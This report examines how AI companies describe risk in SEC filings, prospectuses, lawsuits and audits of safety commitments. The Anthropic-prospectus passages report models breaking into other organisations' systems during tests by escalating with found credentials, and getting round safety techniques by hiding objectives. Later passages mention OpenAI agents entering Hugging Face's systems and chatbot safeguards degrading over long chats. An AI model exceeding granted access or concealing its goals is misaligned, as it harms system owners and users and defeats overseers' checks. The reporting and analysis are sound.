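| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |
| Representational harms | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large. The same gap appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society, and Microsoft for 60% and none. General carelessness can't explain this gap, since the same lawyers presumably reviewed both kinds of warning.

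A company that discloses many risk types will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, repeating this a thousand times. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data. For system failures, the figures were 54% in the shuffled data and 62% in the real data. Chance therefore doesn't explain the silence about social system harms, but there is only modest evidence that companies foresaw system failures in particular.

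Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in who can make the company pay. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain, claim compensation or stop using the product. When disinformation spreads or power becomes more concentrated, the harm falls on everyone, and usually no individual has a claim. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so they have no reason to disclose a harm that costs them nothing. Consistent with this explanation, 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems matched passages that named only the company as the party harmed.

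Some results fit this pattern less well. Fraud should worry companies whose products criminals use, yet they had no relevant warning in force for 42% of fraud incidents, perhaps because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, although many involved injured workers or failing products. The companies' size may explain this, because a harm that would ruin a start-up can be immaterial to Amazon.

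The method could also understate how much companies disclose about social harms. The researchers looked only at passages built around a sentence that mentions AI or an AI technique. If a social media company warned about misinformation on its platform without mentioning either, it would count as having disclosed nothing.

### Changes over time and after incidents

The share of incidents that companies had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The number of undisclosed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, while disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, mostly because a few large companies had broadened their warnings and were having many more incidents. Alphabet accounts for 165 of the 307 system failures disclosed since 2024. Once a company has warned that its AI may give false answers, every false answer its chatbot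 gives counts as disclosed, so the falling percentage overstates any growth in candour.

The fall is also hard to attribute to regulation. The EU's AI Act and its rules for large platforms took effect in these years, and President Biden issued an order on AI. But disclosure of different types of risk rose together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which the researchers read as a response to a common shock rather than to any one rule. Companies had also begun to sell products that could fail in new ways, which alone would have given them more to disclose.

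The study also found that after incidents an existing warning covered, companies left the passage unchanged or made revisions that added nothing about the risk in 88% of cases. Only 23 incidents, about 1% of all 1,901, led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. In July 2022, for example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in its risk factors after a fatal crash. Companies reported another 33 incidents themselves. Where they had given no earlier warning, they added one by the next report in only 9% of cases.

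This is fairly good evidence that risk factors don't change much after an ordinary incident, but weaker evidence about pressure events, because most incidents in the databases are too small to threaten a company of Alphabet's size. A better test would include only incidents that led to a lawsuit, a fine or an investigation, and the researchers propose linking their data to such records.

The study also does not show that disclosure makes companies safer. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition after a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press. They do cite one encouraging precedent. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Unlike those records of past events,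 AI companies' risk factors mostly describe what might happen.

The study's main limitation for judging AI developers is that most of them were private. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet, and TikTok, Anthropic and X come next. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results describe these companies better than they describe the developers whose safety language attracts the most attention.

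Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge four other limits. The databases depend on journalists, who cover large English-speaking companies most. A warning can match an incident's risk type and still be inadequate. The language models may have misread some passages. The researchers could not see what each incident cost, so a missing warning might mean that the incident cost the company little or that the company hid a large cost. They don't accuse any company of breaking the law.

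### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is the first long filing by a company that sells little except frontier AI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, and the document became public almost five months later. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO prospectus. Length alone is weak evidence of candour, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reason to warn about extinction, used 50,400 words for its risk factors.

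The sentence that drew the most attention concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes it in full, and it is more guarded than the headlines suggested. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. In Claude's constitution, a public document about how its models should behave, the company states its own view, writing "we believe" that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history.

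Similar differences appear when one compares the prospectus with what Amodei has said in public.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | People have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| AI agents | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
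| Regulation | Government should be able to block dangerous models | Rules that Anthropic supports could raise its costs and slow its growth |

In these passages the company kept Amodei's subjects but left out the probability and the date. A lawyer would probably advise that, because a number gives a plaintiff something to dispute and adds little protection. Anthropic's founders also wrote to the same readers in a letter at the front of the prospectus, which sounds much more like the essays. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the founders' statement that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself".

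The extinction warning in Anthropic's S-1 is weaker evidence of the company's sincerity than it seems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that the company had been saying such things for years. After Amodei had put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, leaving the subject out would have invited the charge that Anthropic told the public one thing and investors another. Lansing suggests that the filing also limited what Anthropic could say in public. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned of disaster, Amodei could hardly play down the danger while a draft prospectus described it.

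Self-protection is also only a partial explanation for warning about extinction, because the warning would help as a legal defence only after a lesser catastrophe that left shareholders and courts in place. Companies may also have a commercial motive. Ortutay describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company tries to attract business customers by emphasising caution.

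### Admissions about the past

The passages about past events are more informative. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders can check parts of this account because the owners of those systems have their own records.

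Nolan also reports Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company wrote that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Claude also writes a large share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. A developer that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to volunteer this.

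However, the law gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the break-ins. Companies get into trouble when they describe something they know has happened as a mere possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk. Once Anthropic had decided to warn that its models might act outside its control, leaving out the break-ins would have been legally risky. These passages are still better evidence of Anthropic's character than the warning about extinction, because they make factual claims that could be false. But they are just as much evidence of what liability can make a company disclose.

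Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus includes harms to other people only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. The company mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a business dean who runs a register of AI harms, wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public.

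Chakravorti's complaint resembles the findings of Allmendinger and colleagues, but Anthropic went further than the companies in their sample. It told investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and harm society. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' method, this passage would probably count as disclosing the risk of concentrated power, while listed companies missed 95% of the incidents involving it. The pattern found among large technology companies may therefore not hold for developers that made such dangers part of their public identity.

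### Safety statements as a business risk

Anthropic also told investors that talking about safety is a risk to the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Anthropic warned that it might face investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. It did not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

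Two further sentences bear on how liability affects safety language. Lansing quotes Anthropic's claim that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify treating it more strictly than less open competitors. Chakravorti quotes its warning that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". In both, Anthropic describes a penalty for candour, and in the first it says regulators have already imposed one. That claim also suits the company, because it presents official scrutiny as punishment for honesty when some of that scrutiny may have been a response to how its models behaved.

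If candour costs Anthropic money, its shareholders now have a reason to ask for less of it. But Anthropic told investors that it would probably keep advocating for rules that could slow its growth. Amodei's November essay, which asked for government power to block dangerous training, appeared within weeks of the prospectus. This is an early sign that the company meant what it told investors, but a stronger test will come when a warning threatens the share price. Anthropic's blog posts from June to November need careful reading, because securities law restricts what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares. The June announcement gave almost no details and included a notice that it was not an offer to sell anything.

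### The comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX, which has owned the Grok developer xAI since February 2026, prepared its own prospectus at nearly the same time. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 1 June, the day Anthropic submitted its confidential draft, so the two companies wrote under the same securities law and administration. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, whose filing also had to cover rockets and satellites.

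SpaceX told investors that the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws were risks to xAI, as was Grok's "Spicy Mode", which might generate "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" (MLex, 2026). PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a milder description from the same filing, in which SpaceX said it had designed such modes to be "more candid, direct, or less reserved". SpaceX also warned that it might lose access to some markets because authorities in several countries were already investigating xAI over sexually abusive images, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

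These warnings closely follow legal exposure. Each involves an identifiable regulator or victim, as Allmendinger and colleagues would predict. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a prospectus, which implies that SpaceX did not. Yet SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has warned for more than a decade that AI could threaten humanity, so a company's filings evidently don't always include its executive's public fears. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, which may explain some of the difference, but a catastrophe caused by Grok would still be material to its shareholders.

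SpaceX's filing also departs from its chief executive's public statements about space projects. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, found that the company was far more cautious with investors in April than Musk had been in the preceding weeks. Musk had promoted data centres in orbit and settlements on the moon and Mars, while SpaceX warned that these relied on unproven technologies and might never be profitable. Legal review seems to have restrained Musk's optimism much as it removed the figures and dates from Amodei's warnings. A filing that is calmer than an executive's speeches is therefore not evidence that the company is hiding a danger, unless it also leaves out facts that the company knew.

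OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had submitted a confidential draft and had not decided when to sell shares. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027. When OpenAI publishes the prospectus, it will probably have to tell investors about the lawsuits over users' deaths, in a document where the law penalizes omissions, while its lawyers continue to deny in court that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

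## What companies say when they are sued

OpenAI made that denial in November 2025, in its answer to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April, aged sixteen. It published a blog post about the case on the same day. The two texts had different readers, and a careless sentence could have had different consequences in each. A change of mind can't explain the differences between them, because OpenAI released them within hours of each other.

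### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking and hurried its GPT-4o model to market to compete with Google. They want the company to check users' ages, give parents controls and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm.

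In its answer, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as TechSpot reported. It said that he had broken the terms of use, which forbid users to seek advice on self-harm, and cited a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. OpenAI also said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, that ChatGPT had referred him to sources of support more than 100 times and that he had worked around its safety filters.

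In its blog post *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to handle mental health cases with "care, transparency, and respect". It offered Raine's family its "deepest sympathies", explained that a defendant has to respond to the allegations, and warned that its response included "difficult facts" about Raine's health and circumstances. The post does not mention misuse or the terms of use.

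The table sorts both texts by the crisis response strategies that Coombs and Benoit described. It also includes a post about ChatGPT's safeguards that OpenAI published on the day the family sued.

| Strategy | Blog post, August | Court answer, November | Blog post, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, or blame someone else | None | ChatGPT did not cause the death; the user misused it and broke the terms | None stated, though it prepares readers for "difficult facts" |
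| Attack the accuser | None | None reported | The complaint used "selective portions" of the chats |
| Praise one's own record | Layers of safeguards | More than 100 referrals to support | Safeguards are in place |
| Diminish | Systems "did not behave as intended" at times | The user evaded the filters | None |
| Express sympathy | For people in "heartbreaking cases", unnamed | None reported | For the Raine family, by name |
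| Correct the problem | A list of planned changes | None reported | A general promise to keep improving |
| Apologise | None | None reported | None |

OpenAI put its denial in the court answer, where the law required a response, and its message of sympathy and improvement in the November post, where the public would read it. The texts don't contradict each other, but either one alone gives an incomplete picture of OpenAI's response. Some of the coding is debatable. For instance, the 100 referrals could count as a denial that the product was defective.

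The denial is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's attitude than it seems. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer can lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers plead every defence they might need. OpenAI's list of five overlapping kinds of use, joined by "and/or", looks like a result of this practice. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised free speech as a defence in another case, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Nearly all such answers would contain a denial, whatever the companies privately believed.

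Lawyers have more choice about which facts to emphasise, and the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, criticised the ones OpenAI chose. He told reporters that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Transparency is the only one of the three qualities OpenAI promised that outsiders can check to any degree. OpenAI gave the court the full chat transcripts under seal, citing the sensitivity of the material, and complained that the family had quoted selectively. In an update on 17 December, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. Privacy was a reasonable ground for sealing them, but the family, whose privacy was most at stake, wanted less of the material sealed than OpenAI did.

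### The post of 26 August and what followed

OpenAI was more candid about its product in August than in either November text. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it wrote that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It did not say that either failure had occurred in Raine's case.

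The August example weakens one argument in the November answer. More than 100 referrals would show that the safeguards often worked, but OpenAI itself had said that a conversation can include correct referrals and still go wrong later. Raine could have evaded the filters, and the filters could also have weakened, but we can't tell from the number of referrals which mattered more.

OpenAI published its frankest account of the weakness on the day of the legal threat, although legal caution would predict guarded language from that day on. The rules that limit the use of later repairs as evidence wouldn't clearly cover an admission published alongside one. Perhaps OpenAI judged that the news coverage would hurt it more than the admission would.

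The suit probably affected the timing of the post more than its content. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent cases had led it to publish sooner. In an earlier post, it had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". State attorneys general were also applying pressure. The day before the suit, 45 of them had warned 12 companies that the companies would be held accountable for AI products that exposed children to harmful content.

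OpenAI did change its product. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced a 120-day programme and promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them later that month. In late October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The Decoder reported that the share of acceptable responses on suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI put reliability in long conversations above 95%.

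OpenAI took longer to release a feature that lets adults nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis. The company was "exploring" the idea in August 2025 and announced the feature's release in May 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It later added summaries that help the model notice risk that builds over many messages. OpenAI reported that, on one model, the summaries improved its measure of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

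OpenAI wrote and graded these tests, so the figures can't show how many people the changes helped. But they rule out the simplest form of decoupling, because the product itself changed. Parental controls were among the family's demands, but OpenAI announced its plan for them on the day of the suit, so it had almost certainly started planning them earlier. TechSpot nevertheless attributes several changes to the lawsuit, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18, and reports that OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations a month later.

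### When assurances become evidence

After the Raine family sued over a death, several states sued over the safety language itself. They sued under consumer-protection laws that let a state act against a deceptive claim without proving that it injured a particular person.

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the state's attorney general cites OpenAI's web page for parents and then writes, "Not so." Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas followed on 23 October. The table lists four of these suits, and its last column contains allegations.

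| Suit | Main laws | What the state says OpenAI misrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; public nuisance | That safety is "core to our mission", that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and that it is reliable for health and business tasks |
| Arkansas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | That ChatGPT is safe and suitable for teenagers |
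| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | That ChatGPT is a safe tool |
| Texas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act | That ChatGPT is safe and reliable, and that it has human emotions |

The details come from the Florida complaint, Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026), KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

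Some of the challenged statements are much easier to check than others. A court could well dismiss "core to our mission" as puffery. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes more concrete statements challenged in the October suits, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not fulfil. If OpenAI had never made the pledge, the states would have had less to base their claims on.

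Vague statements may not protect companies much in Texas, however. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, argue that the attorney general reads the state's law as covering old, obscure or subjective statements, even if no consumer relied on them. If Texas courts accepted this reading, the careful company in the signalling model could no longer make a vague claim without risk, and would have to choose between a specific claim and silence.

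The Texas petition begins with a 2015 remark it attributes to Altman, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The quotation helps the state argue that Altman knew of the danger, and OpenAI's marketing helps it argue that the company concealed it. This kind of deception is easiest to prove against a company that has both warned of danger and offered reassurance. A developer could reduce its legal exposure by dropping either kind of statement, but it has more reason to drop the warnings because reassurance sells subscriptions.

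Plaintiffs also use OpenAI's recent disclosures against it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October complaints cite OpenAI's own account of how its agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and that Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that when Florida asked in September for a temporary order restricting OpenAI, the state's attorney general said the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology.

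Besides fines and new wording, the states want limits on how OpenAI develops and releases models. Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation, a halt to testing of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and a ban on self-improving models until the company can show that they will act in line with human values. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. These requests resemble the approval before release that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 and has since opposed.

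OpenAI's public replies follow a pattern. It told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It told Texas that it works with experts to reduce risks. Both replies end by asking for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". In Benoit's terms, OpenAI praised its record and promised corrective action, and it left any denial to its lawyers. A state could ask OpenAI to prove that its protections are "industry-leading".

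These ten suits are not independent judgements. The eight October suits share outside counsel and contain long identical passages, and the Texas petition repeats Florida's phrase "a web of deceit". Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, proposed hiring a law firm on a contingency fee, which gives the firm a stake in the size of the award. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial backing from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. None of this makes the allegations false, but it makes the number of suits a poor measure of how misleading OpenAI was.

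In the only ruling reported in these suits, a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling concerns which court should hear the case and does not settle whether any statement was deceptive.

### SB 53's rule on false statements

The state suits rely mostly on general consumer law, but California also has a rule written for this industry. SB 53, codified in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule applies outside official reports too, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break it.

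The rule exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose an executive says that a model can't help build a biological weapon. If the company's tests had shown that it could, the executive has no defence. If a careful test missed the danger, the exception should apply. Sincere belief would not be enough if nobody had run a test.

According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. With these changes, companies can make honest forecasts about catastrophe with fairly little legal risk. The changes don't affect claims like the Raine family's, because a single death falls far below the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

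The best-documented complaint under the law came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026), but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a narrower reading in the model's safety report.

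The allegation could reach a court only if the attorney general took it up. If ambiguity turns out to be a good defence, developers will benefit from writing unclear frameworks. If it doesn't, they will have a reason to make their commitments more exact, or narrower. OpenAI's clarification did both by specifying when the safeguards apply and reducing the number of models that need them.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

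In a suit filed on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had made an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The allegation concerns public statements that the companies' leaders had made six days earlier in support of slowing AI development.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, but each may decide independently to produce less. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs can't plead an agreement by alleging parallel conduct alone. The subscribers therefore need to show that Amodei's call and his rivals' endorsements amounted to an agreement. Companies that wanted a secret cartel would be unlikely to announce it, but a company can still use a public announcement to invite rivals to collude.

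The states' case depends on OpenAI's assurances being false, whereas the subscribers' case is stronger if the companies meant what they said. Florida and Arkansas also want courts to delay OpenAI's new models, so the company faces suits both for moving too fast and for supporting a slower pace. It could address both complaints by slowing down on its own, so antitrust law discourages joint pledges in particular. A developer might prefer a joint pledge if it fears that rivals will overtake it.

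Anthropic kept speaking publicly after the suit, and in November Amodei asked Congress to require a wait between models. A required wait is legally safer than a private agreement between companies, because antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby for legislation, even when they lobby with competitors. But Amodei had already asked the government for an antitrust waiver in September, before anyone sued, so the suit may not have changed his approach.

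### Does liability make companies say less?

These complaints make it easy to argue that liability silences AI developers. A complaint can open with a remark about the end of the world that was made eleven years earlier, and plaintiffs can call a disclosure about runaway agents an "admission" within weeks. A lawyer who read the Texas petition would advise an executive to stop speculating about catastrophe.

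Companies can also be sued for saying too little about risks. The Raine family accuses OpenAI of failing to warn parents about known dangers. Florida objects that advertisements for ChatGPT did not disclose that it can be wrong, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes a similar claim in the October suits. Liability gives a company reasons to say less about catastrophe in interviews and more about ordinary dangers to its users, a change that a total word count would not show.

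OpenAI's language about safeguards has become more specific since August 2025. In its first post, the company wrote that safety training "may degrade", and two months later it published success rates. A plaintiff could quote those rates, because a 91% success rate on the suicide-related tests means that 9% of responses fell short.

OpenAI became more guarded about the lawsuits themselves. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February after a court had grouped several cases, the company repeated its four principles from November word for word. It asked readers to "reserve judgment" and no longer discussed any particular family. With more suits on the way, lawyers would want language that fitted all of them.

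Outright withdrawals are harder to find. Florida's complaint notes that OpenAI used to say ChatGPT's memory feature made it "more helpful as you chat" and now says that it makes responses "more relevant and personalized". The new claim is softer, but it is more about usefulness than safety, and the complaint doesn't date the change or connect it to a lawsuit. OpenAI also deleted "safely" from its mission statement, but that isn't a clearer case.

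The summer of 2026 offers a better test of whether lawsuits silence companies. Florida had sued in June, naming Altman personally, so he knew that a state was collecting his statements. He still spoke openly about the Hugging Face breach and endorsed a slower pace in September. In October, on the day eight more states sued, a spokesperson said that OpenAI would keep sharing details of incidents involving its AI, according to Stan. This counts against the claim that lawsuits stop companies from talking about safety. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they make companies say less, since OpenAI might have said even more without the suits, and Hugging Face knew about the breach anyway.

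All these examples come from OpenAI, an unusually visible company, and lawsuits are a poor sample even of its conduct. Lawyers and reporters choose dramatic cases, and researchers have no public text to code if OpenAI settles a family's complaint quietly or an executive deletes a warning from a draft.

### What lawsuits bring out

Suits can also make a company reveal more than it intended. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, a process called discovery, and what one plaintiff obtains can help another. Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, and the jury heard excerpts from the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In its complaint, Florida quotes a 2017 entry, "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit", to argue that the company's leaders were planning to make a profit while the company still publicly described its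 mission as free of the need for one.

Checking a company's safety language requires evidence beyond its wording, such as internal documents. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." A leaked strategy paper from that January had described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, The Decoder reported. The two statements are compatible, because a company can compete for people's time by being useful. But the states can cite the paper to challenge OpenAI's assurances, and minutes or test results could settle the matter more clearly.

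Courts don't publish everything that plaintiffs obtain. Judges seal some documents, and a settlement can end a case before the rest come out. A company's staff may also write less down for fear of discovery, and nobody would be able to detect this silencing by reading the company's blog.

The private cases in California could yield the most useful evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say when it learned this. If internal tests show that it knew before Raine began confiding in ChatGPT, then it kept a known danger from users until the August post. If it learned of the weakness only that summer, it disclosed the problem quickly, despite having strong reason to keep quiet on the day Raine's parents sued.

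## Audits of stated commitments against conduct

Internal test records could show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards were weak, but few outsiders see such records. Most audits of whether developers keep their promises have relied only on what the companies publish. Better evidence on whether language predicts conduct comes from a few promises that became expensive to keep and from tests that outsiders ran.

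### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, reporting publicly on capabilities and risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. They searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough documentation. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

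The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple came last at 13%. The security of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, listed as 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another because Palantir gets no points in one version and full marks in the other. In both versions, at least ten companies had documented nothing about it. They might have poor security or might not want to reveal details that could help thieves, and some of them hardly develop models at all. The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is just as hard to interpret, because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically.

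The scoring method is partly circular because it largely compares companies' promises with their own descriptions of how they kept them. A developer would get zero for careful testing it never wrote about, but could get full marks for poor testing if it described the tests well. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

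Some indicators are less circular than others. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and the institute could have contradicted a false account. For public reporting, the commitment is to publish, so a missing document breaks it. The average score on that commitment was 64%. Anthropic met all seven indicators and OpenAI met five, missing those on its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

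The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. Points and zeros were almost equally common, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. That puts Cohen's kappa at roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for Allmendinger and colleagues' coding of incidents. Small gaps between companies' scores, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore mean little.

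A company could get a perfect score even if the commitments had changed nothing. For example, every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the models.

### What safety frameworks oblige companies to do

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, so they should be better guides to conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each part, and two others checked the results for consistency.

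Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the median company 18%, and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. Nine of the 12 frameworks had nothing on finding previously unknown kinds of risk, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

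These scores also measure what companies write, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The Emirati company G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, with a framework that the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in this ranking, but scores 5% to DeepMind's 20% on AI Lab Watch, an index that covers a wider range of safety practices.

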